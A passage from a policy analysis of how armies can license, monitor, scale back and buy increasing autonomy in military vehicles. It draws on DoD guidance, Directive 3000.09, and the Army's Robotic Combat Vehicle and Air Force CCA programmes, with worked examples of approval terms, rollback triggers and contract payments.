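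The restrictions could come from formal methods, according to James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki, who wrote the study's appendix on the subject. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that can check every state a program might reach, instead of a sample. The resulting proofs hold only under certain conditions, which would become restrictions on the licence. For example, engineers might prove that the truck never leaves its lane provided that it stays below 30 km/h and has a satellite signal. The licence would then require both. By the same logic, the army could widen the licence once engineers had shown that the truck also keeps its lane without the signal.

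This makes it unusually clear what each extension changes, but a self-driving truck has too many possible states to check. Edmonson and Chaki acknowledge that formal methods are difficult to apply to large systems. Where a full proof isn't feasible, they suggest running many random simulations to estimate how often the system breaks a rule, and adding monitors that intervene while it operates. A system that keeps learning would need continuous certification, because it may soon differ from the version that was licensed.

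The military already has bodies that could act as licensers. The Institute for Defense Analyses notes that organisations such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group essentially act as certifying bodies, although their work is poorly integrated with development and testing. A board may therefore first see the truck when it is finished, too late to ask for a sensor or recorder that engineers should have built in.

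Porter and colleagues, who compared new systems to newly qualified doctors, propose widening a system's permissions in a spiral, towards riskier tasks and less supervision. They also want testers to measure how flexible a system is, because software tuned very closely to one task can be costly to adapt to the next.

### Where the comparison with drivers fails

A driving examiner watches a candidate for perhaps 40 minutes, often in daylight and good weather, and then lets them drive at night, in rain and in unfamiliar towns. This works fairly well because people who have some of the abilities needed for driving usually have the others. Someone who recognises a cyclist at noon will usually recognise one at dusk and know what to do about a fallen tree.

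Software can do very well at one task and fail at another that looks almost the same to a person. The US Army's trucks in Saudi Arabia, for example, could follow a leader but stopped for speed bumps. Porter and colleagues write that when testers can't see how a system makes its decisions, they can't infer how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. A machine's licence therefore has to list the conditions it covers, including many that would be too obvious to mention to a soldier.

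Licensing software has some advantages over licensing soldiers. The same software can take a test 10,000 times, and if it passes, the army can license every truck that has the same software and equipment. But an update can change how all of those trucks drive overnight. Unlike a soldier learning to drive a new vehicle, updated software can also lose abilities it had before, such as recognising pedestrians.

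Human licensing also has a well-developed way down. Authorities can suspend a driver's licence, restrict it after an illness, or require another test.

### What an assurance case carries over

An official needs to know which parts of the old evidence support a new step. An assurance case helps by breaking the argument into pieces. Engineers start with a top-level claim, for example that a truck is safe enough to drive a certain road by day with nobody on board, and split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

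Suppose the army wants to extend that daytime approval to night driving, and at about the same time the supplier offers an update to the obstacle-detection software.

| Claim in the daytime case | If the truck drives at night | If the detection software changes |
|---|---|---|
| It can stop within 12 metres from 30 km/h | Carries over unless the road is more slippery | Carries over if the braking software is separate |
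| It sees a person in time to stop | Engineers must argue it again | Engineers must argue it again |
| It stays on the road | Must be argued again if it steers by camera | Depends on whether steering uses the new software |
| A remote supervisor can stop it | Needs new tests with tired supervisors | Carries over |
| Civilians stay off the road | Needs a new check of guards and local habits | Carries over |

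SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* recommends the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's form of argument, which distinguishes evidence from "warrants", the reasons why the evidence supports a claim. The truck's record of 2,000 clean miles by day is still accurate when it drives after dark, but the warrant no longer holds because the camera has much less light to work with.

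Engineers can prepare for later steps by working backwards. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, starts with the claims a programme will eventually have to defend, then works out the arguments, evidence, measurements and instruments it needs to defend them. An army that expects to want night driving could fit thermal cameras to its first trucks and start recording, even if approval for daytime driving doesn't depend on the cameras.

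For updates, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends code isolation, in which developers keep safety-critical software separate from the rest so that testers can check noncritical changes lightly. This saves a lot of work if the two are actually separate, but the guidebook warns that modular designs can hide growing dependencies between their parts. For example, a new data-logging program might slow the computer enough to delay braking by 0.2 seconds, even though nobody has changed the braking software. A truck at 30 km/h would then travel another 1.7 metres before it brakes.

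The guidebook acknowledges that confidence in a whole assurance case is hard to assess. If engineers are 95% confident in each of the five claims in the table, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how far their doubts overlap, and a clear diagram of the case isn't enough to determine the figure.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance limits what the truck can do while it is moving. A simple monitor sits between the driving software and the brakes, throttle and steering. The guidebook calls this monitor a deterministic "wrapper", meaning it always responds to the same situation in the same way.

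In a typical design, the driving software proposes a command several times a second. Before passing it on, the monitor calculates whether the truck could still stop safely afterwards. For an obstacle at distance $D$, the test might be

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m \le D,$$

where $v$ is the truck's speed, $\tau$ the delay before it brakes, $a$ its deceleration and $m$ a safety margin. If the command passes, the truck carries it out. If it fails, the monitor overrides the driving software and brakes. The monitor then records the event, and a person decides whether the truck may continue.

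At 30 km/h, with a half-second delay, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a 3-metre margin, the monitor has to act when the obstacle is 14 metres away. It can do this without information about why the driving software failed to slow down. Engineers can check one inequality far more thoroughly than a neural network, so under the guidebook, weaker evidence about the driving software would be enough when a validated monitor is on board.

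How much weaker depends on whether the driving software and the monitor fail together. Suppose the driving software gives one dangerous command per 1,000 miles and the monitor misses 1% of them, so that one gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers could support the 1% figure by planting 300 dangerous commands and checking that the monitor stops them all. But if half of the real dangerous commands involve obstacles that neither program can detect, because both use the same camera, one gets through about every 2,000 miles. The monitor should therefore have its own sensor.

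A monitor can also have the wrong limit. If the road is muddy and the truck can slow at only 2 metres per second squared, a monitor that assumes dry ground brakes too late, and the truck hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. The guidebook describes finding the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

A monitor also can't help when stopping is dangerous, as it may be for a truck in a convoy under fire. If engineers make it too cautious, it will strand trucks, and it won't detect a truck that drives safely to the wrong outpost. On an armed vehicle, a monitor could stop the gun from firing outside a permitted sector, but no similar numerical limit can determine whether a person inside that sector is an enemy.

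Edmonson and Chaki say that engineers must verify the monitor itself, and the logic that switches control, by other means. They also think engineers would have to adapt monitors for groups of machines. Five trucks could each obey their own limits and still block a road together.

### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons need approval from much more senior officials. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires two reviews, with some exceptions. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again before fielding, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

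To support these decisions, testers must run realistic developmental and operational tests, look for unanticipated behavior, and check for vulnerability to cyber attack. They must also confirm that the military can quickly reprogram AI algorithms with new data.

After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing. Testers must check that software changes haven't degraded critical safety features. A change to the "state transition matrix", which sets out how the system can move from one operating state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole system. Suppose a truck can already stop when it loses contact and drive between waypoints, but needs an operator's permission to set off again. An update that lets it set off by itself removes a human decision without adding a new state.

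As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That set a deadline of 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, and no new version seems to have appeared by early November.

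The memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes it. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Outsiders can't easily judge which barriers are unnecessary. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive, so the public can't tell how often a review has changed or stopped a weapon.

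### The missing way down

These schemes are much clearer about extending permission than about taking it back. The Department of Defense guidebook's account of task-based certification covers withholding a certificate from a system that hasn't earned it, but not withdrawing one already granted. It assumes the system will keep improving. The spiral that Porter and colleagues summarise leads towards more risk and less supervision. The parts of Directive 3000.09 that the guidebook reproduces require more testing after certain changes, but don't specify what the weapon may do until that testing is done.

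A political declaration on military AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by the time of the guidebook, comes closer by calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Switching a machine off is necessary in an emergency, but it is a crude remedy when the truck has only started getting stuck more often.

Armies and regulators do scale back autonomy in practice. The US Army put soldiers back at the wheel when it took its trucks to Saudi Arabia, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways while they continued to drive on other streets. But they rarely publish rules, agreed before a failure, for what will trigger such a change and how far autonomy will be scaled back.

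A recent Pentagon memo on defences against drones contains part of such a rule. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo on 28 September 2026 and reissued it in November as a "corrected copy". Officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A time limit is a simple way to reverse a step, because permission ends unless somebody renews it.

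By contrast, the rest of the memo mostly makes approval easier. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for those who approve one. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This prevents needless duplication, but for software that changes every week, how often it is reviewed again depends heavily on who decides which changes are material.

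### A sample approval

In a hypothetical example, an army uses six automated trucks to carry supplies along a 12-kilometre gravel road. Each has a soldier in the cab as a safety operator, and the army wants to run the trucks without them. Its approval might contain these terms.

| Part of the approval | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Driving from gate to gate; soldiers load, unload and reverse the truck |
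| Operating conditions | Daylight, visibility above 100 metres, dry or damp gravel, at most 30 km/h, road closed to civilians |
| Cargo | Water and food, but no fuel or ammunition |
| Supervision | One soldier at a control station for every two trucks, with a recovery team 20 minutes away |
| Software | The version that passed the tests |
| Duration | 500 trips or 90 days, whichever comes first |

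The army wants fewer than one trip in 20 to end with a stranded truck. By the usual 95% confidence standard, it can accept up to two strandings in 126 supervised trips. A trip also counts as a stranding if the soldier took over and replay shows that the truck would otherwise have stayed stuck.

The truck has stopped for a dummy in all 300 tests, so it probably fails to stop for at most 1% of people in similar positions. If somebody strays onto the closed road on one trip in 500, the truck should fail to stop for a person on at most about one trip in 50,000. The risk of injury over the 500 approved trips is therefore at most about 1%. The official can compare this with the danger to the soldiers who would otherwise make those trips.

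The approval also needs signals that show when these assumptions no longer hold.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Truck hits a person or fails to brake for one | Once | All six trucks stop, and later runs need a soldier in the cab until there is a new approval |
| Strandings | Three in a block of 20 trips | Soldiers return to the cabs |
| Interventions by the runtime monitor | Twice the rate in the supervised trips | Soldiers return while engineers look for the cause |
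| People on the road | Two sightings in 100 trips | Soldiers return until guards have closed the road again |
| Change to safety-critical software | Any | Soldiers return until engineers have argued the affected claims again |
| End of the approval | 500 trips or 90 days | Soldiers return unless the official renews it |

The army should choose triggers that balance fast detection against false alarms. A good truck that gets stuck on 2% of its trips has a 0.7% chance of getting stuck at least three times in a block of 20 and setting off the trigger, or about 16% over all 25 blocks. If the rate rises to 20%, the trigger has a 79% chance of catching the problem in the next block, and takes about 25 trips on average. Reacting to a single stranding would catch the problem sooner, but the army would put soldiers back in the cab unnecessarily in a third of the good truck's blocks.

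All six trucks should normally return to a lower level of autonomy together because they share the same software. An exception is a fault that engineers can trace to one truck, such as a cracked lens. Before autonomy is raised again, the engineers should find the cause, fix it and repeat the tests for the claims it affected. A month without incidents is not enough, since the safety operators may have prevented them.

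A commander who needs the water has a reason to ignore a trigger for reducing the trucks' autonomy, and may think it worse to put soldiers back on a dangerous road. One solution is to let any supervisor or local commander reduce the autonomy immediately, but let only the official who signed the approval restore it. If a commander overrides a trigger in an emergency, the official should have a record of it the same day.

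Stepping down to human drivers requires trucks with steering wheels and six drivers in the unit who still know how to drive them. If those drivers have moved to other jobs, or haven't driven the route for a year, the unit can't step down in practice, even if the approval allows it. The army could have soldiers drive one trip in ten to stay in practice, but this would give up a tenth of the reduction in exposure. A truck built without a cab doesn't have this option, so its approval would have to name another fallback, such as adding an escort vehicle with a safety operator, or parking the truck and sending a different one.

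## Buying autonomy in increments

Even after an official approves running the six supply trucks with empty cabs, the army needs a contract that covers the software, money that hasn't expired and a supplier that still wants the work. American procurement ordinarily settles these things years ahead. Officials write down what a system must do, a company designs and builds it, and operational testers check the result near the end. In a staged programme, the later requirements depend on how the earlier steps turn out, so officials can't write them at the start.

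### Why a fixed specification suits autonomy badly

Tate and Sparrow (2018), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, attribute the difficulty to the lack of an engineering theory in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*. An engineer can calculate how much traffic a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, so inspectors only have to confirm that the builders followed the design. Engineers have no similar way to use a self-driving truck's algorithm and training data to predict how well it will drive, so developers have to build it, try it and change it.

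In American programmes, engineers experiment until the technology is mature, then pass Milestone B and develop a product on a schedule and budget that are supposed to be predictable. Tate and Sparrow expect autonomy to push much of the experimenting past Milestone B, where managers have few tools for dealing with it.

The first problem is estimating cost. The usual methods add up a known list of tasks, so they can't handle a loop that engineers may have to repeat. Suppose one round of testing, diagnosis and redesign takes six months and has a one in three chance of solving the problem. An estimate that allows for one round will be right a third of the time. The work will take 18 months on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will still be unfinished after two and a half years. Tate and Sparrow recommend updating the estimate continually, but note that programmes have strong political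 reasons not to.

Requirements also become harder to write, because many of them concern what the system must not do. A rifle's safety certificate covers whether the rifle might explode, but not whether a soldier might shoot someone on their own side. The army prevents that by screening and training soldiers. With an autonomous weapon, the designers have to prevent such shootings. They also have to design the division of work between people and the machine, and a programme manager usually has little authority over that. If a follower truck works well only when the lead driver slows down before bends, the manager can change the software but may not be able to change the driver's instructions.

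A single late test works reasonably well for a fighter aircraft. Testers try it in a few match-ups, such as two against two and two against four, and engineers understand the physics well enough to fill in the gaps. Software, however, can fail abruptly between two conditions it handles well. Tate and Sparrow would therefore have testers try hard to prove the system undependable throughout development, and keep the whole record as evidence. They also point out that the rule requiring a "production representative" test article is about tooling and production lines. A truck could meet that rule by coming off the final production line, even if engineers will retrain its software on different data a month later.

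Their argument is based on the nature of the technology and does not compare programmes. Some of it applies to any complicated software, and it is much weaker at low levels of autonomy. Engineers have decades of theory for a truck that only uses radar to keep its distance, so an army could buy that truck under a fairly ordinary contract. That kind of contract fits less well as the army adds autonomy.

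### Releases, interfaces and options

The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway replaces a single delivery with a series of releases. In the planning phase, users describe their needs broadly and agree to take part in development. In the execution phase, developers deliver a first release that troops can use, then add new capabilities at least once a year. They reorder the remaining work as they learn what users value.

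Annual releases commit a programme to a schedule without fixing everything it will deliver. But a release can go out because a year has passed, whatever the test results, so an army has to separate releasing a function from permitting its use. A supplier could include night driving in its third release, and the army could leave it switched off until officials approve it. In the meantime, the software could run in shadow mode after dark.

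The pathway suits software much better than vehicles, which is one reason to buy them separately. An open interface makes this possible. It is a published description of the messages that pass between the software and the vehicle, such as steering commands and camera images, and any company can build to it. But the description won't cover everything that matters. Software that drives one truck safely may crash another whose brakes respond 0.3 seconds later, even though both trucks accept the same messages.

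The contract also needs options, which give the army the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a price agreed now. Suppose a trial of supervised trucks costs \$10 million, and software that lets them run with empty cabs costs another \$40 million. The software has an even chance of working and is worth \$70 million if it does.

| Arrangement | Average result for the army |
|---|---|
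| Commit to both at the start | \$15 million loss |
| Run the trial, then buy the software only if the trial shows it will work | \$5 million gain |
| The same, but the supplier raises the price to \$65 million after the trial | \$7.5 million loss |

The second row shows the financial case for staging, but overstates it by assuming that the trial always gives the right answer. The third row shows how a supplier can take the gain away. After spending \$10 million on a successful trial, the army is better off paying anything up to \$70 million than walking away, and a supplier without rivals can work that out. An option fixes the price while the army still has other bidders. But a supplier may refuse to name a price, or name a very high one, because nobody knows how many rounds of redesign the later software will take. The army could pay the supplier's costs during the experimental work and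 fix the price only of software that already exists.

Options on quantity are common. For example, the contracts for the Army's prototype supply trucks let the Army buy more trucks. An option on autonomy would let it buy the right to take the soldier out of the cab once the truck has met a stated standard.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) was the US Army's plan for an uncrewed scout and escort that soldiers would control from a crewed vehicle nearby. At first the Army wanted three sizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The lightest would weigh up to 10 tons and be expendable in combat. The heaviest would weigh up to 30 tons and survive as well as a crewed vehicle. In 2022 the Army started again with a single vehicle.

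The Army planned to spend \$905 million on development between fiscal 2023 and 2029, based on the sum of the yearly figures in HigherGov's *Tactical Unmanned Ground Vehicle (TUGV)*, a summary of the budget documents. It had money for only the first years of the plan. Of the total, \$250 million was for 2023 and 2024, and \$562 million was a forecast for 2026 onwards, which Congress hadn't yet considered.

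The new programme bought the robot in parts, as Breaking Defense reported in July 2024.

| Part | The Army's plan |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A competition between four companies, with \$24.7 million in first contracts |
| Driving software | An in-house package, the Robotic Technology Kernel, possibly with commercial additions |
| Weapons and mine-clearing equipment | Separate purchases or in-house development |
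| Radios | Silvus Technologies, at least for the early work |
| Crewed control vehicle | Not settled; BAE Systems had begun talks about adapting an armoured carrier |

Each of the four vehicle companies was due to deliver two prototypes by August 2024. The Army would then choose one company, give it further requirements for a second round of prototypes, decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip the first unit the following year. The software followed a separate schedule under the software pathway, with yearly releases to improve driving on different kinds of ground.

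Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programmes, said that buying in parts spread the risk. The vehicle was a moving deck with power and data connections, so the Army could change what it carried. But one industry source said the programme had decided to "boil the ocean", and others complained that nobody had told them how the parts would come together. If each of the five parts had an 80% chance of being ready on time, and the delays were independent, all five would be ready on time only about a third of the time. Splitting the purchase kept the Army from depending on one supplier but made it responsible for fitting the parts together, and its record there was mixed. Earlier in 2024 it had cancelled a long-range howitzer that it was developing in-house.

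Dean didn't expect the early robots to have much autonomy. Soldiers would have to stay close and control nearly every move by radio. Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman, who directed the Army's planning for new combat vehicles, said the robots would be less autonomous than the Army wanted, but he thought it should field them anyway because soldiers couldn't start experimenting without them. An industry source warned that if the Army rushed out a robot in the hope of improving it later, it could end up fielding "garbage" that soldiers would discard.

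Norman was right about experiments, since a few poor robots in a training area can teach an army a great deal, but the warning holds for units that have to rely on the robots. The Army's schedule mixed experimentation with fielding, because it set a date for equipping the first unit while officials were still working out what soldiers could do with such limited machines. A teleoperated robot might have been good enough to look round a corner or clear a lane through mines, but nobody could tell until the Army chose a job for it. Failing to choose one was a more basic fault than starting with little autonomy.

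### Whose software?

The Army's ground vehicle research centre had worked for more than 12 years on the Robotic Technology Kernel, the software that stopped trucks for speed bumps in Saudi Arabia. Dean defended in-house development, saying the Army could use the software in other robots and wouldn't depend on one company. He described the kernel as a toolkit, with different companies supplying the tools.

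The Army was already paying for some of those tools through the Defense Innovation Unit. Their joint project, Ground Vehicle Autonomous Pathways, drew 33 proposals and began with five companies, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army, DIU Partner on Prototype Software for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. Lt. Col. Chris Orlowski, who managed the RCV, wanted to use self-driving technology that already worked on American highways. By mid-2024 the project had eight companies, with four working on navigation, two on machine learning, and two, Anduril and Palantir, on integrating the software. Dean said the Army would review each investment periodically and didn't intend to pick a winner. Companies complained that they couldn't see how any of this work would get into the RCV.

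They also disagreed with the Army about how to pay. Under one proposal, the Army would buy an algorithm for a single payment and add it to the Kernel, but an industry source thought many software companies would refuse to sell part of their work for use in a package they considered flawed. Dean objected to the alternative, buying software as a service, because the Army would have to pay whenever it wanted a change. The industry source replied that the government was calling commercial software too expensive without having asked for prices at volume. The source had a commercial interest, but the Army could easily have answered the complaint by requesting those prices.

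The Senate Armed Services Committee sided with the companies and urged the Army to reconsider paying for the Kernel. The technical evidence was less favourable to them. After an off-road software assessment in June 2024, an official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" in off-road autonomy. Another called the technology "not that great" and said soldiers often had to step in. The Kernel's failures on a Saudi highway therefore didn't show that a company's software would do better in a forest. To find out, the Army would have had to run the rival packages on the same vehicle over the same ground, preferably ground new to all the developers.

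### Why the Army stopped

Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that Textron had won the vehicle competition. At about the same time, Army leaders put the RCV on a list of cuts as part of an exercise to move 8% of the budget to higher priorities, and the Army never signed the contract.

The documents contain little about why the Army stopped developing the RCV. On 1 May, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and the chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, published a letter announcing the Army Transformation Initiative. They promised to cancel programmes that deliver "dated, late-to-need, overpriced, or difficult-to-maintain capabilities", but according to the Congressional Research Service they didn't mention the RCV. The same day, Dean told his staff by email that "RCV will stop development" and that the future of the robotic software was unknown. The passages quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army to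 cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* contain no explanation.

One unnamed Army source said the Army still needed robotic combat vehicles but didn't want to settle on a single vendor and "pay almost \$3 million per copy". Another agreed that the aim was to reopen the competition. Two senior defence officials later confirmed the cancellation in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Army was moving to a cheaper approach rather than giving up on such vehicles. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, called the decision "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*.

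None of these people gave low autonomy as a reason. That spring the Army also stopped production of a crewed light tank and ended work on a new helicopter engine, so programmes were losing funding for reasons other than weak driving software.

Low autonomy may still have contributed, because whether \$3 million is too much depends on what the robot can do. Under the 2024 plan, each robot needed two operators and a share of a crewed vehicle. A robot that could scout a valley by itself would have been easier to justify at the same price. This is an inference, and the price alone may have been enough. The RCV is therefore poor evidence against starting with little autonomy. It doesn't support that approach either, since no unit ever received the vehicle.

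### A second restart, under new rules

The Army asked companies about a replacement in August 2025. It wanted prototypes for a "limited operational assessment" that would inform production, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, from a company that runs defence conferences, puts the price limit at \$650,000 per vehicle. The Army could buy four of the new vehicles for the price of one RCV. The lower price may widen the range of uses where limited autonomy is enough.

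That November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of the acquisition system. He replaced the offices that ran individual groups of programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have more freedom to trade performance against speed and to move effort between projects. He also told them to prefer commercial products and modular designs. In principle, the new role helps staged autonomy, because one official can end work on a robot that did badly in a trial and expand work on one that did well.

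The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, described the first results in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (December 2025). The Army had ended the Robotic Technology Kernel and would now share an "autonomy reference architecture" with companies, asking them how robots should communicate and what the software should look like. It also planned to organise the work by mission, such as breaching obstacles or reconnaissance, and find the right company for each. Miller said some companies are very good off-road and others on roads. Starting from the mission corrects the RCV's worst fault, because the Army can test a breaching robot against a specific job.

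Miller also wanted the Army to stop projects that no longer made sense, "even if they're new". A contract for software to control mixed groups of soldiers and robots, which the Army had awarded to AeroVironment only that autumn, was already in doubt. In a staged programme, it makes sense to stop early if a trial went badly. But Miller's test was whether a project still matched the Army's direction, and a project can fail that test before anyone has tried the robot. If the direction changes every year, no system will stay in use long enough to qualify for a second increment of autonomy.

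Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* reports that the services cancelled several prominent uncrewed programmes near the end of development because officials believed they could buy cheap equipment off the shelf. The Pentagon's overhaul also shortens testing. Mortin, who recommends component tests and simulation, writes that the order "does not call for cutting corners". Whether programmes cut corners in practice depends on whether they pay for these substitutes for longer testing.

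The Army has requested more money for the new approach. Its request for the Ground Robotics budget line rose from \$28 million in fiscal 2025 to \$227 million in 2026, according to HigherGov's *Ground Robotics*, though part of the increase comes from merging other robotics work into that line.

### The Air Force's split

The US Air Force also buys the machine and its software separately. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first version, called Increment 1, and both designs flew in the second half of 2025. Collins Aerospace supplies the mission software for the General Atomics aircraft, and Shield AI supplies it for Anduril's. This software plans how to carry out a task such as searching an area.

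The Air Force owns the interface between the software and the aircraft, so it could in principle move either company's software to the other aircraft. It wrote the interface rules and left the software to two competing suppliers, whereas the Army wrote the RCV's core software itself and asked companies to contribute pieces.

The Air Force has publicly described the required autonomy only in outline. A pilot in a crewed fighter will assign tasks to the uncrewed aircraft, which will otherwise fly itself, and a person will authorise any use of weapons. This combines a high level of automation in flying with a low level in the decision to shoot. The Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026 and is preparing a second increment with its own requirements.

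The Air Force got further than the Army, but the way it bought the software may have had little to do with that. Aircraft have had autopilots for a century, and at 30,000 feet they don't have to deal with ground obstacles such as ditches or piles of leaves. Judging the method would require seeing the Air Force replace one supplier's software with another's and counting how many tests it had to repeat.

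### Paying for what the truck has done

A company is more likely to win the army's order if it promises a high level of autonomy. If one bidder offers a truck that needs a soldier in the cab and another offers, for the same price, a truck that doesn't, the second looks better, and the army may not find out for two years whether the promise was realistic. By then it has trained soldiers on the truck and lost touch with the other bidder.

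Payment for demonstrated performance makes the promise expensive to break. For the six supply trucks, the schedule might look like this.

| What the supplier has to do | Payment |
|---|---|
| Deliver trucks that meet the standard with a soldier in the cab | \$6 million |
| Pass the army's own test for driving with empty cabs by day | \$4 million |
| Complete 500 driverless trips within the agreed limit on strandings | \$3 million |
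| Deliver night-driving software that passes its test, if the army takes up the option | \$5 million |

A supplier that expects to succeed can count on \$13 million before the option. One that privately thinks it has a 30% chance of passing the empty-cab test can expect \$8.1 million at most. If the work costs \$10 million, the second company should stay out or offer something more modest. This arrangement risks leaving the army with only large suppliers, because small companies can't wait two years for most of their money. Smaller payments for intermediate tests would help.

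The army has to run the test and control the number of attempts. If a truck that doesn't meet the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%. A failed attempt should therefore count towards the final result unless the engineers have found and fixed the cause. The payment also shouldn't depend on the number of takeovers, which the supplier's safety operators could lower by intervening less.

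### Paying twice

The buyer risks paying for the same software or evidence more than once. When the Army changes suppliers, the old company may own the existing recordings, and the new one then has to start collecting again.

American rules base the government's rights to software mostly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of it, it can do almost anything with the software. If both sides paid, it can usually share the software with other companies for government work. If the company paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower, and for commercial products it normally gets much the same licence as other customers. A company that has spent billions on software for taxis or freight trucks won't hand over its source code for a contract covering 41 army trucks.

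The army needs the interface description, all the recordings from its own trucks, a log of takeovers that includes the software version running at each one, and the right to give these to a rival company. It also needs permission to keep running old versions in simulation, because it can't replay a takeover properly without the version involved. It can do without most of the source code. The rights it needs cost least while several companies are still competing for the contract.

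Tate and Sparrow want testers to record what goes on inside the software, so that when a truck misses a threat they can tell whether the software failed to detect it, failed to recognise it or recognised it but didn't report it. They warn that a vendor may see this as an attempt to take intellectual property that the army hasn't paid for. Before anyone installs the software, the contract should therefore list the signals to record and who may see them.

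Recordings lose some value when the equipment changes. If the old truck had one camera at 2 metres and the new one has three at 3 metres, the army can't test the new software simply by replaying the old footage. The log would still show where the old trucks got into trouble, and the army could send the new ones there first.

Retesting needs its own budget, because a manager who pays for it with money meant for new features will be tempted to do less of it. Suppose checking an update to safety-critical software takes ten days at a test track that costs \$50,000 a day. Testing monthly updates would cost \$6 million a year, and testing quarterly ones \$2 million. A contract could include four such tests a year at a fixed price and make the supplier pay for any extra test needed because an earlier update failed, which would give the supplier a reason to test properly before sending an update.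 According to HigherGov, the Army already has a budget line, Robotics Development, that pays for virtual testing and system safety tests across its robots, so each programme need not bear the cost separately.

### Money that runs out between steps

Congress normally allows two years to commit research money, three for most equipment and one for operating costs. Requesting more also takes a long time. If a trial ends in March 2027, the president will usually have already sent Congress the request for fiscal 2028. The next chance to ask is for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, 19 months after the trial. By then, the software that passed will be out of date, and the engineers may be working on something else.

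The army could ask for the money before the trial ends, but it would then have to spend it or lose it, which would make a bad result unwelcome. Congress can reduce that pressure by approving the money but withholding it until the army reports that the truck has met the standard. Congress often places similar conditions on defence spending.

Another remedy is to merge budget lines, so that officials can move money from a machine that failed its trial to one that passed. For fiscal 2026, Congress let the Army combine 13 lines for drones, defences against drones and electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026), but it didn't grant all the flexibility the Army had asked for, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Budget Line Consolidation For C2 In FY ‘27*. Lawmakers have reason to be careful, because separate lines help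 them see what the Army is doing. In June 2025 the Army still hadn't briefed them on its plans to cut programmes, according to Defense One's *Congress would like the Army to show its work on ‘transformation’* (2025). An army would have a stronger case for flexible funding if it published the standard for each step in advance.

The supplier also has to survive the gap. Driscoll prefers companies with civilian customers because, when Congress delays the Army's money, "they're not relying on us to keep their lights on" (DefenseScoop, 2025). That approach works better for trucks than for an armed scout, which has no civilian buyers, though its driving software might.

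Good contract terms can't protect a programme if the buyer changes its mind. The Army's Future Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System, a reconnaissance drone, had open interfaces, negotiated data rights, competing prototypes and a place in a flexible funding trial, according to HigherGov. The Army dropped it in the same round of cuts as the RCV. A Department of War budget notice then listed \$27.1 million of the programme's money as available for other uses.

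## Whether waiting for evidence costs more than it saves

Staged autonomy takes time. Somebody has to run the trials and judge the results before switching on the next function, and soldiers go on driving the trucks in the meantime. A critic can accept all the statistics about miles driven without incident and still object that more people may die during the wait than an imperfect machine would kill.

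### The case against waiting

The objection to waiting for evidence is that soldiers die while a better system is in testing, and delay can indeed be deadly. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and that years of delay in supplying them led to hundreds of deaths. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, using his own experience and interviews with officials, companies and people who have fought in Ukraine.

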